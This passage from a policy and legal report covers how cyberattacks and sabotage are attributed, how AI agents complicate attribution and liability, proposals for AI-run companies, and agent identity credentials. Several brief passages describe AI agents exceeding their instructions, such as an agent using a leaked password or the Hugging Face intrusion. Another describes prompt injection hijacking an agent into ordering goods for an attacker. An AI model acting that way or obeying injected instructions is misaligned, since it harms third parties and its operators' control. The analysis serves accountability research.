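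| The attackers' servers and routers | No view of how the attackers first got in | Largely overlap with Static Tundra's |

One detail counts slightly against a common author. The Polish wiper skips a list of folders, and one name on the list, "program files(x86)", lacks a space. ZOV has a similar list with the name spelled correctly.

ESET published the weaknesses in its own case, which is good practice. Sandworm had usually operated in Poland covertly or disguised its sabotage as ransomware, but this attack was neither covert nor disguised. ESET attributed only the wiping to Sandworm and said that another group might have broken in first. In 2025, ESET had already confirmed that a group called UAC-0099 was breaking into Ukrainian targets and handing them to Sandworm.

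Both sides could be right if there was a handover, but that does not fit CERT Polska's findings well. The attackers used the infrastructure resembling Static Tundra's to break in, but also to steal data, open the connections through which they deployed the wiper, and damage a server's disks. On the published evidence, CERT Polska had the better case, because a general approach to wiping files is easier to imitate than a network of hacked routers. The main weakness in its case was that nobody had publicly linked Static Tundra to a destructive attack before.

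The governments publicly attributed the attack on 13 July 2026, six and a half months after it happened. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* blamed Centre 16, and EEAS's *Cyber / Russia* accused it of sabotaging Polish heat and power plants. Neither statement gives a confidence level or evidence about the Polish attack. Both match CERT Polska's finding, but an outsider can't tell whether the governments had independent intelligence or mostly relied on evidence from the same routers.

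In response, Britain sanctioned 24 individuals and entities and the EU sanctioned 13, but most were not the ones blamed for the attack. The British announcement lists GRU officers, cybercriminals and the staff of a pro-Kremlin media company, but no one from the FSB. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* notes that Centre 16 was not on the EU's new list either. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that Vladimir Putin had dismissed such allegations as baseless the month before.

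### Balticconnector

Early on 8 October 2023, something tore open Balticconnector, a gas pipeline under the sea between Finland and Estonia, and its pressure suddenly fell. Large ships broadcast their positions, so Finnish police could compare the ships' tracks with the time and place of the break. Within two weeks they were focusing on the Newnew Polar Bear, a Chinese-owned container ship registered in Hong Kong. The Finnish navy then raised a six-tonne anchor from the seabed beside the pipeline, at the end of a long drag mark, and photographs showed that the ship was missing an anchor.

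This attribution to a machine is more solid than most. The crew's intentions were harder to establish, and by then the ship had sailed on to Russia. In August 2024 it emerged that a Chinese investigation had accepted that the ship broke the pipeline but blamed a storm. Anders Adlercreutz, a Finnish minister, had already said he found it hard to believe that a crew could drag an anchor for hundreds of kilometres without noticing. His doubt is reasonable, but a tired or incompetent crew could plausibly have missed it in bad weather, and the drag mark would look the same whether or not they meant to do it.

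The pipeline was out of service for about six months. In May 2025 the ship's captain appeared in a Hong Kong court on a charge of criminal damage, an offence that covers recklessness as well as intent, so even a conviction might not settle whether he meant to do it. No government has formally accused another of ordering the damage. (After the tanker Eagle S damaged a power cable in the same sea in December 2024, Finland did seize the ship, and its prosecution ran into the limits of Finnish jurisdiction.)

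### Saboteurs for hire

Across Europe, police have arrested people who committed arson or vandalism for strangers they met online, often on the messaging service Telegram. In March 2024, arsonists set fire to a warehouse in east London that held goods for Ukraine. Detectives arrested the organiser, a small-time drug dealer named Dylan Earl, within about a month. He had taken instructions from a Telegram account called "Privet Bot" and recruited others to start the fire. British authorities concluded from the messages on his phone that he was working for the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation that serves the Russian state. In October 2025 a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison, but whoever ran the Privet Bot account has never appeared in court.

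Two months after the London fire, someone set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said two Ukrainian teenagers had done it for a promised €10,000 and a used BMW. Ten months after the Vilnius fire, the prosecutors publicly traced the order through a chain of go-betweens to Russian military intelligence. A court later sentenced one of the pair, who was 17 at the time of the attack, to more than three years in prison.

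Finding the operator is fairly easy here, unlike in most computer intrusions, because a person has to turn up with petrol and a phone. There is less evidence about who directed him. He may know his paymaster only as a screen name, and some recruits don't realise that they are working for a state. Officials can be sure who the sponsor is from intelligence that they never show a court. The sponsor loses only a recruit who cost a few thousand euros, and can find another the same way.

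### Does naming the culprit deter?

Governments now name culprits fairly often. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff writes that states have become better at attribution and, contrary to conventional wisdom, have attributed much of the significant activity. It is less clear whether this discourages attackers.

Officials argue that exposure hurts the attacker. In July 2026 the EU said, in EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, that it was "significantly raising the costs" for Russia by combining public blame with sanctions. Rid and Buchanan collected some evidence that exposure disrupts attackers in the short term. The people behind a spying operation called Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in February 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until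 almost 160 days after the report.

Supporters can also point to China's 2015 agreement with the United States not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. It came a year after the indictment of the five Chinese officers, and under the threat of sanctions. Chinese intrusions into American companies did fall, though the fall had begun before the agreement.

The Russian cases offer little evidence that exposure deters attacks. ESET investigated more than ten destructive attacks by Sandworm in 2025, five years after the United States indicted its alleged members. Cisco and the FBI published descriptions of Static Tundra's methods in August 2025, four months before the attack on Poland. Rid and Buchanan warned in 2014 that states might stop worrying about exposure if it had no serious consequences.

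A government that wants to frighten its neighbours may not mind being suspected of an attack. It needs them to guess who was responsible, but with enough doubt to make retaliation awkward. An official accusation that brings little punishment leaves both the suspicion and the doubt in place.

The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can count the attacks that fear of exposure prevented. The evidence that exposure disrupts attackers for weeks or months is stronger than the evidence that it has a lasting deterrent effect. Publishing the details also helps investigators with attribution, even if it deters no one. CERT Polska identified the cluster behind the routers by comparing them with what Cisco and the FBI had published in August.

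### When the intruder is an AI agent

The Polish attack was also an early example of AI weakening this kind of evidence. At the manufacturing company, the attackers used a different wiper, a script that CERT Polska named LazyWiper. Its file-overwriting routine was written in a different style from the rest and had nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The routine seemed designed to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting everything. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of the script, and that because the script had no distinctive features it "cannot be used in attribution".

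If two rival groups ask the same model for a wiper, they may get much the same program, with quirks that come from the model. Finding those quirks then wouldn't change the odds that one group rather than the other was behind the attack. An AI agent that picks its own commands during an intrusion would likewise make the operators' habits harder to recognize. It can work through the night in any time zone and write phishing emails without the language mistakes that once gave attackers away.

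Agents also weaken arguments based on an attack's skill and scale. Analysts could say that only a few governments were capable of Stuxnet, but agents make expertise and labour cheaper. The Hugging Face intrusion came from a test that had got out of hand, but an investigator who saw human hackers coordinate on that scale would have suspected a large organisation with a plan. False flags probably become easier too, since security companies publish detailed descriptions of each group's methods and an agent can read them all.

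Other clues should remain more reliable. An agent still needs servers, accounts and a way to pay for them, and CERT Polska based its attribution on routers. The choice of target also reflects what somebody wanted, at least when the agent is following its instructions.

Agents may also leave a kind of evidence that human hackers rarely do. A model provider's records can include the operator's instructions and the agent's account of each step, as Anthropic's did for a largely AI-run espionage campaign in 2025. Having these records is closer to having a suspect's phone than a piece of malware. Attackers can avoid creating them by running an open-weight model themselves.

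Intent will probably be the hardest part to prove, as it was with the anchor. The best proof that a state sponsored an attack is often an intercepted order, but an agent can break into a system without being ordered to. The lack of an order would therefore not clear the state whose agent it was, and finding the agent on a government server would not prove that the government had chosen the target. A government caught this way could say that its agent had exceeded its instructions, an excuse that has been more plausible since the Hugging Face intrusion.

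## When an agent's act counts as its principal's

Investigators can establish as a matter of fact, from logs, accounts and payments, that an agent was X's, but a judge can accept that finding and still conclude that X is not legally responsible for what the agent did. A government that says its agent exceeded its instructions has conceded that the agent was its own, but not that it is legally responsible for the agent's actions. Similarly, a delivery firm can admit that a burglar was one of its drivers and owe the householder nothing, because he committed the burglary on his day off.

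Lawyers also use "agent" more narrowly than engineers do, to mean a person who has agreed to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The rules for human agents are old and fairly settled, but some of them fit software badly.

### Five routes to a human agent's principal

Suppose Cedar Ltd employs a woman to buy its office equipment and tells her to spend no more than $5,000 at a time. Cedar can become responsible for what she does in five ways.

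| Route | What makes Cedar answerable | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual authority | Cedar told her to do it | She orders laptops for $4,000 |
| Apparent authority | Cedar's conduct led the seller to believe she had authority | She orders $8,000 of laptops from a seller whose earlier $8,000 bills Cedar paid |
| Ratification | Cedar approves afterwards, knowing the facts | She orders $50,000 of servers, and Cedar finds out and keeps them |
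| Employer's liability | She does harm in the course of her job | She hits a cyclist while driving to a supplier |
| Negligence | Cedar chose or supervised her carelessly | Cedar never checked her record of fraud, and she defrauds a supplier |

For apparent authority, the seller's belief must rest on something Cedar did, not just on her word. Employer's liability is usually the best route for an injured stranger, because it applies even if Cedar took every care and had forbidden what she did. But it covers only acts within the scope of the job. Arbel and colleagues cite a California case in which a hospital was not liable for an employee's sexual assault because the assault fell outside that scope. A negligence claim can cover acts outside it too, because it is based on Cedar's own wrong.

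### Software is not an agent in law

The American Law Institute's standard summary of US agency law, published in 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A program can't agree to act for anyone, and nobody can sue it. So if Cedar replaces its buyer with an AI agent, a court would normally treat the agent's orders as Cedar's own.

Treating an agent's act as its principal's mostly works for contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which two programs can make a binding contract even if no human looked at it. It is harder when the outcome depends on what somebody knew or intended.

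That was the issue in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut off the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. A trading program belonging to B2C2, one of the customers, found too little data to work out a price and fell back on a preset one, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The exchange's software was closing out other customers' positions at the time and bought ether from B2C2 at about that price. The market rate was around 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received roughly

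10 ÷ 0.04 = 250 times

the going price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued mistake, because a contract can fail if one side knew that the other was badly mistaken about its terms. But no human on either side knew of the trades as the programs made them. The majority therefore considered what the programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, knew and believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had included the fallback price to protect B2C2 when data was short and had not expected to profit from anyone's error. B2C2 won the contract claim. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest, reasonable trader would have concluded on seeing the price.

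The majority's method depends on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The court could look to Boonen's state of mind because he had chosen the price of 10. When an AI agent sets a price after an hour of reading market news, nobody has chosen that price, so a court would find nothing relevant in the developer's state of mind. Mance's question is easier to apply to an agent, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the trade.

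In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake without having to decide what knowledge to attribute to the chatbot. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had itself failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but few seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

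California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. From January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### States and their proxies

International law faces the same problem when governments act through others. The main text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of them as binding law. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army or intelligence service, even when they disobey orders. Under Article 8, it is responsible for anyone else only if they were in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.

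Judges have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group for the group's acts to count as the state's. In the 1980s the United States paid, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped choose their targets. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986) the International Court of Justice held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

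In 1999 the appeal judges of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that test too strict. In the *Tadić* case, they had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Belgrade. They held that *overall control* is enough for an organised armed group, meaning that the state supports the group and also helps to organise or plan its military activity in general. For individuals and loose groups, they still required specific instructions or later approval.

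| What the state did for an organised armed group | Effective control | Overall control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid and armed it | No | No |
| Also helped plan its campaign in general | No | Yes |
| Directed the operation in which the wrong occurred | Yes | Yes |

The International Court of Justice kept to its own test in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide. It said the looser test would hold states responsible for too much that they had not done. This objection has some merit, since a finding of responsibility can justify retaliation.

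A state can also become responsible for an act later by adopting it as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the court treated the seizure as Iran's act only after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities kept the hostages.

The strict test gives states a reason to supervise their proxies loosely, because looser supervision weakens the case against the state, even if it makes the proxies more dangerous. An official who wants to hurt a neighbour and avoid responsibility can supply money and weapons, discuss targets in general terms and stay out of each operation. Other duties limit this advantage, because a state is still responsible for its own wrongs. The court found the United States responsible for arming the contras, and Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. Such wrongs resemble negligence in private law, and both lead to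 a lesser finding than responsibility for the act itself.

AI agents would make it easier for a state to distance itself from an attack. A human proxy usually needs some operational direction, but a contractor could give an agent a broad goal and let it choose the targets and timing. Nobody would then have directed the operation. Article 8 also refers only to persons. If an army unit ran the agent itself, a court would probably treat the agent as equipment and the attack as the unit's own act.

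### Four hard cases

Suppose a company tells its agent to find the cheapest supplier, and the agent uses a leaked password to read a rival's price list. If an employee had done this, the company would probably be liable, since employers avoid liability only when the employee wasn't serving any purpose of theirs. But the agent isn't an employee. If a court treats it as a tool, the login is the company's own act, but the main US anti-hacking law requires intentional access, and nobody at the company intended the access. The rival would have to prove negligence instead. In the Hugging Face intrusion, it is similarly hard to connect the act to anyone who intended it.

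Whether an agent's act counts as a state's depends on who ran the agent. The commission's commentary on the Articles explains that a state giving lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take the risk that they will carry out the instructions unlawfully. It does take that risk with its own organs. An intelligence service that ran the agent itself could not defend itself by showing that the task it gave was lawful, but one that hired a contractor to run the agent might.

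An agent can also be hijacked through *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads and follows. Suppose a hijacked agent orders a thousand laptops for delivery to the hijacker. The seller saw a valid company account with a history of paid bills, so the company may well have to pay, by analogy with apparent authority. If the agent instead attacked a third party, the victim would not have relied on any appearance of authority. The victim would have to find the hijacker or show that the company had been careless, which gets easier as the risk becomes better known. If a state had instructed the hijacker, the attack would count under Article 8 as that state's act, not the act of the state whose agent was hijacked. A government that knew of the hijacking could still be at fault for letting it continue.

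When a company's agent hires another agent, the company's liability depends largely on whose account the second agent runs under. An agent on the company's own account is another of its tools, but one that belongs to a business selling a service looks more like an independent contractor, and people who hire contractors are usually not liable for their wrongs. A company could therefore reduce its exposure by having its agents hire outside agents for risky work. People can limit their liability in the same way, but they have to find and instruct each contractor, whereas an agent could hire hundreds in an afternoon. When the principal is a state, each additional agent in the chain makes effective control harder to show.

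The last case is an agent that keeps running after its owner has died or been dissolved. A human agent's authority ends when he learns that his principal has died, but software may receive no such notice, and it keeps trading as long as there is money in the account. The owner's estate probably has to honour the trades, at least until the broker hears of the death, and an executor who finds the agent and leaves it running could be negligent. Victims are worse off if the owner was a company that has been dissolved, because there may be no one to sue once its assets are gone. States can seldom avoid responsibility this way, because a state remains responsible for what an office did even after closing it. But an agent left behind by a disbanded proxy group is under no state's control, so Article 8 would not cover what it does afterwards.

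### A protocol that claimed to have no owner

The Ooki DAO case shows what a court can do when people say that nobody is in charge. A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) is a group whose members hold digital tokens that they use to vote on how to run a program on a blockchain. In August 2021 the company bZeroX gave a DAO control of its software, which let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies. One founder told token holders that when regulators asked the company to comply, it could do nothing, because the community would own everything.

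In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. The DAO had no address, so the agency delivered the court papers through the help box on its website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick also ordered the agency to serve the founders, who still held tokens. In December he ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a legal category that includes many clubs. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 he fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website taken down.

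The commission reached this point by suing a group of people instead of the code. In March 2023, another federal judge in California went further in a suit by users who had lost money to a theft. He let them argue that token holders were partners in an ordinary partnership. If so, each holder could owe the whole debt, because they had not formed a company that could have protected them.

Both rulings have limits. The Ooki judgment came by default, so no opponent tested its reasoning at trial, and it did not order any individual token holder to pay. The approach also depends on people who still direct the software, so it would be of little use against an agent that pays for its own servers and takes instructions from no one.

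### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues don't think identifying the person behind an AI's act is enough. Thin identity, which ties the act to a person, leaves a victim with nothing when that person is dead, abroad or penniless. It also won't deter harm that no person could have prevented. They compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for a murder committed by an employee, but never the employee.

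Punishing an AI directly requires thick identity, which means sorting AI software into lasting units with coherent goals. Such units are hard to define. Seventeen copies of a model might be one agent or seventeen, and two copies told to book flights to different cities might cooperate or compete.

One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and the law would require its owners to be identifiable. The AI in charge would hold a secret key and issue limited digital tokens to other AIs. These tokens might let one copy inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank would check a token's signature and limit, regardless of which copy presented it. Investigators could trace a token back through each delegation to the company and its owners.

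Anything an AI did with a valid token would count as the company's act, and the company could not argue that the AI had exceeded its authority. This would settle several of the hard cases. A sub-agent with a token would bind the company, and presumably a hijacked agent with one would too.

Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and the company owns both. If courts take money from companies that cause harm, the AIs in charge have reason to be careful and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies whose AIs choose badly whom to share control with run out of money and close.

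The theory is clever, but it is a prediction about how software will respond to incentives. An agent that needs only one more day to finish its task has little reason to protect the company's savings. The token scheme has a more immediate weakness, because under the proposal an unsigned act does not count as the company's, and an agent breaking into a server is unlikely to show its token. The A-corp would therefore be more useful for broken contracts than for intrusions.

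### A shield for the owners

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability, so that they could normally lose only what they had put in. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that, among other risks, legal personhood could let people evade liability by offloading it onto an agent. They also doubt that personhood is needed, since existing tort, property and company law can hold people to account. Jenkins (2026), commenting on a similar plan in Delaware, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

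Some invented figures show the incentive. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and a safeguard costing $20,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected loss is

1% × $5,000,000 = $50,000 a year,

so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the company has only $200,000, the owner's own expected loss is

1% × $200,000 = $2,000 a year,

and he saves money by doing without it.

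Arbel and colleagues reply that owners could still be liable in other ways. Courts can *pierce the veil*, or make owners pay personally, when a company has too little capital or is a cover for fraud. An owner who ordered the harm, or negligently built the system that caused it, would be directly liable. They argue that making an owner pay deters nothing when no owner could practicably have prevented the harm. They add that limited liability would encourage people to register agents they might otherwise run anonymously, and they are willing to drop it if it works badly in practice.

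The point about registration is the strongest. The argument about deterrence is weaker, because even an owner who can't foresee what his agent will do decides whether to run it and at what scale. If he had to pay for all the harm it caused, he might run fewer agents or buy insurance. Exceptions for fraud and negligence require evidence of what the owner knew, which is often missing. A capital or insurance requirement matched to the possible harm would answer the objection better.

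### Delaware and Argentina

Delaware's version is the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, would test AICs for 30 months in a supervised programme. Each company would have one owner and an AI agent as manager, and the agent would have to keep a signed record of everything it did.

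The draft partly closes the gap that *Quoine* left. It presumes that the AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A victim would not have to prove what a programmer knew or intended. But the knowledge and intent belong to the agent and its company, so they don't by themselves make the owner liable.

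The owner is immune from claims based on agency law if the company was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act. Among other things, the company must have held at least a minimum amount of cash or near-cash, which the Secretary of State would set. How well this requirement protects victims depends on that minimum, which has not been announced. The owner loses the immunity if he used the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or let it do business that he knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. Another clause preserves the owner's liability under other law for his own conduct, so victims should still be able to sue him for negligence.

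The draft also covers agents left running when their owner dies, goes bankrupt or dissolves. In that case, the company dissolves too. A legal representative "may" then wind it up, and a court can appoint a receiver if there is cause. The company can keep trading for a reasonable time while it is wound up. Firms in the test programme must be able to switch their agents off, but the draft doesn't say who would do this once the owner was gone.

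The biggest weakness of Delaware's draft for tracing is that it lets the owner be another Delaware company, whereas Arbel and colleagues want owners to be identifiable humans. The test programme also accepts only legal entities as applicants. The draft puts the owner's name on the public record, but that could be the name of a limited liability company whose own owners aren't listed in any register. The owner must give the company's registered agent contact details for a human representative, but the draft doesn't require that person to control anything.

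Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators will probably not receive the bill until 2027. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, its main drafter, told the outlet that the liability shield is the incentive for firms to take part. Delaware already earns about a third of its budget from companies registered there, and its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, expects fees from the new entities. She and John Nay, founder of the software firm Norm Ai, promoted the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that she would run the programme and his firm is building the product. Jenkins notes that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the entity would shield owners from liability as intended.

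On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would allow companies run by AI agents, with or without human shareholders (Marval, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*). According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous of these companies would need a human to sign certain documents and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. That left open who would be responsible for what the company did years later.

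The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable human creates the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei answered that a defined legal category would give regulators something specific to identify. In a published reply to Harari, Presidencia de la Nación, the president's office, argued that if AI-run firms are riskier, it matters more to know which assets back them. That is a fair argument for registering such companies and requiring them to hold capital, but it doesn't justify leaving out the responsible person.

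The government has since backed down on that point. On 19 August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, said automated companies would need someone responsible for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The wording was still unsettled, and a full Senate vote was at least three weeks away. Bullrich spoke of physical, human control, but the version she described would let a legal person, which could be a shell company, fill the role.

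## Identifiers and credentials for AI agents

A shop or bank dealing with an AI agent has to find out who is legally responsible for it. Customer checks provide this information for accounts, and an *agent credential* would provide it for the agent itself. The credential is a digitally signed statement that the agent presents to show who stands behind it and what it may do.

### From labelling software to naming people

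The earliest detailed proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), was mostly about identifying software. It suggested an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The ID would contain an identifier (a code for the system followed by a code for the instance) and "attributes", facts that help others decide whether to deal with the instance. The paper tentatively suggested three attributes: the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

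The proposed ID would not normally include the user's name, though it might when the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. In other cases, an investigator would use the ID to identify the company running the system, then use that company's logs to identify the user.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a man who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several AI companies, and each gives its ID to the telephone service. When victims complain, police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. The researchers concede that police could probably identify him through internet addresses too, so the IDs might only save time.

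An ID is useful only if a stranger can check it, and they describe three ways to cheat:

- **Tampering.** Someone alters the ID on its way to the recipient. The encryption that websites already use prevents this.
- **ID spoofing.** Someone invents an ID and claims that a reputable company issued it. A digital signature from the company exposes the lie.
- **Instance spoofing.** Someone copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. To stop this, the issuer has to bind the ID cryptographically to what the agent sends.

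The LEI alone fails the last test because anyone can copy its 20 characters. An ID that passes all three tests can still contain mistakes. For instance, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the model.

In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues split the work into three parts. *Identity binding* can tie an agent to more than one verified person or company, such as the employee who uses it, the managers who review its actions and an insurer that has agreed to cover it. *Certification* provides assurance about how the agent works, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes sensitive data afterwards. An *agent ID* now contains the other two.

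Certification has a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites and often awarded them without doing the checks it claimed to do. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had more use for one. For tracing, binding matters more than certification, because a certificate could show that an agent is well designed without showing whose it is.

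### A registry that holds the name

In August 2026 Hadfield and colleagues published a design for binding agents to people without showing everyone the person's name. It came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and regulators. It would work roughly like this for Cedar Ltd, the invented company with the hidden 13.3% owner:

1. Cedar registers its purchasing agent with an independent registry, which records Cedar as the agent's principal.
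2. The registry issues a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. In identity software, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different code, so two shops can't compare notes and discover that they dealt with the same agent.
3. Cedar files an "agent profile". This lists the AI models the agent uses, the tests they have been through, the agent's supplier, its principal, what it may do and who approved that.
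4. A shop that meets the agent decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm with the registry that it exists, or ask for parts of the profile, which the agent may permit.
5. If the agent causes harm, the registry or another neutral holder of the data discloses Cedar's name after due legal process.

The design needs no new law or government body, and its privacy protection is valuable. Flanagan, an identity-standards consultant, illustrates the privacy risk in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). A record of a traveller's visits to airline websites reveals little, but her instructions to an agent might reveal that she has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview she is hiding from her employer. If every service saw the same agent identifier, they could combine such details into a profile of her.

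The same feature makes misconduct harder to spot. If Cedar's agent places 20 fraudulent orders at 20 shops, each shop sees one bad order under a different code. Only the registry can connect the orders, and it can do so only if the shops report them.

Cancelling an identifier is the least developed step. Hadfield and colleagues want agents' authority to be revocable and point to existing standards for this, but they leave open who could cancel an identifier, on what grounds, and how soon the shops would find out. They also don't specify how the registry would verify Cedar. If it relied on a passport photo and a video selfie, it would face the same problems with nominees and forgeries that banks do.

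### The signed LEI and the agent mandate

The other design makes the company's name public. GLEIF, the foundation that runs the LEI system, already offers a signed version of the code, called the *verifiable LEI* (vLEI). GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending the vLEI to agents with an "agent mandate credential".

It works as a chain of signatures. An issuer that GLEIF has approved gives Cedar a signed credential containing its LEI. Cedar's finance chief holds another credential, linked to the company's, that states her role. She then issues the agent a mandate that specifies the kind of payment it may make, a limit, the permitted counterparties and an expiry date. The agent has its own signing key, which is tied to hers from the moment she creates it.

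To make a payment, the agent sends the whole chain to Cedar's payment provider along with the instruction. The provider checks each signature, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and compares the payment with the mandate's terms. The agent never handles Cedar's bank password, because the provider keeps the account credentials. Each action leaves a signed record for use in later disputes.

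Some conditions change too often to write into a credential. A supplier may go on a sanctions list after the finance chief signs, or the agent may already have spent most of its limit. The working paper therefore adds a separate "policy engine" that checks each payment as it happens, but leaves open whether a bank, a payment network, Cedar itself or someone else should run it. The choice matters because someone has to keep a running total across all the agent's payment providers. If Cedar's agent has a limit of $10,000 a day and uses five providers, each could otherwise approve $10,000 of payments, for a total of $50,000.

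Revocation has a cost as well. The paper considers 28 million agent purchases a day, roughly the number of rides, grocery orders and similar card purchases in the United States that agents might handle. If the payment provider has recent copies of the relevant keys and revocation records, checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond:

28,000,000 × 0.001 seconds = 28,000 seconds, or about 8 hours of one server's time.

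Fetching everything afresh takes several seconds per chain. At five seconds, the total is

28,000,000 × 5 seconds = 140,000,000 seconds, or about 1,600 days of one server's time.

Providers will therefore want to reuse saved copies, so they will sometimes accept a mandate after its owner has cancelled it. Suppose a provider refreshes its records every hour, most recently at 10:00, and Cedar discovers a theft and cancels the mandate at 10:01. A thief's agent making one payment a second could make more than 3,500 payments before 11:00, unless a spending limit stopped it. Fetching the records each time should be worthwhile for large payments.

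*When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026), by GLEIF's chief executive, points out that a hardware key can prove which agent is running on which device, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam. GLEIF has an obvious interest in making the LEI the basis of agent identity, and some of the paper's contributors sell related products, but its reasoning on this main point is sound. The vLEI exists, but the mandate is still a proposal. It has no agreed data format, and payment providers have no standard way to receive and check mandates.

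### One purchase through both

Suppose Cedar's agent buys $4,000 worth of laptops from an online seller. Under the registry design, the agent shows the seller its pseudonymous identifier, and the seller confirms with the registry that the identifier is genuine. Under GLEIF's design, the agent sends its mandate to the payment provider, and the seller may ask to see it too. The parties would learn the following.

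| Party | Pseudonymous registry | Signed LEI and mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller | That a registered principal exists, plus any profile details Cedar's agent releases | Cedar's name and LEI, the officer who issued the mandate and its terms, if the seller checks the chain |
| Payment provider | Cedar's name, from its own customer checks | The same, plus proof that an officer authorised this kind of payment |
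| Identity body | The registry knows Cedar's name and can see who asks about its agent | GLEIF publishes Cedar's company record but need not learn of the purchase |
| Investigator | Cedar's name, after a legal request | Cedar's name and the officer's, directly from the credential |

Neither design reveals the man with the 13.3% share. The chain of signatures ends at Cedar and its finance chief. Both are real, but she may be taking instructions from him.

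For this purchase the signed LEI seems the better fit, because the seller needs a company name for the invoice anyway. It also shows that somebody with the right job approved the spending, which would help in a dispute over authority. But a private individual can't have an LEI, and someone buying medicine or looking for a new job has good reason to prefer a pseudonym. A registry could also combine the two designs by keeping the signed LEI on file and releasing it only when there is cause.

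### What is already in use

Most systems that companies have deployed so far identify the agent's supplier. In one method, the supplier's software adds a digital signature to each request an agent sends to a website, and the site checks it against a public key that the supplier publishes at its own web address. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. The site can then distinguish a real ChatGPT agent from an impostor, but it can't identify the user who sent it. The site's operator does know which company to contact with a complaint, information that Hugging Face did not have in July.

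The payment networks go further because a card always leads to an account. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, lets a merchant check that an agent comes from an approved supplier. According to GLEIF, Visa has been processing live agent payments since that December, and Mastercard runs a scheme that uses "agentic tokens" in place of card details. The merchant may learn little about the customer, but the bank that issued the card has checked the cardholder's identity. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds evidence of what the user wanted by recording the user's approval of either a particular purchase or rules confirmed in advance.

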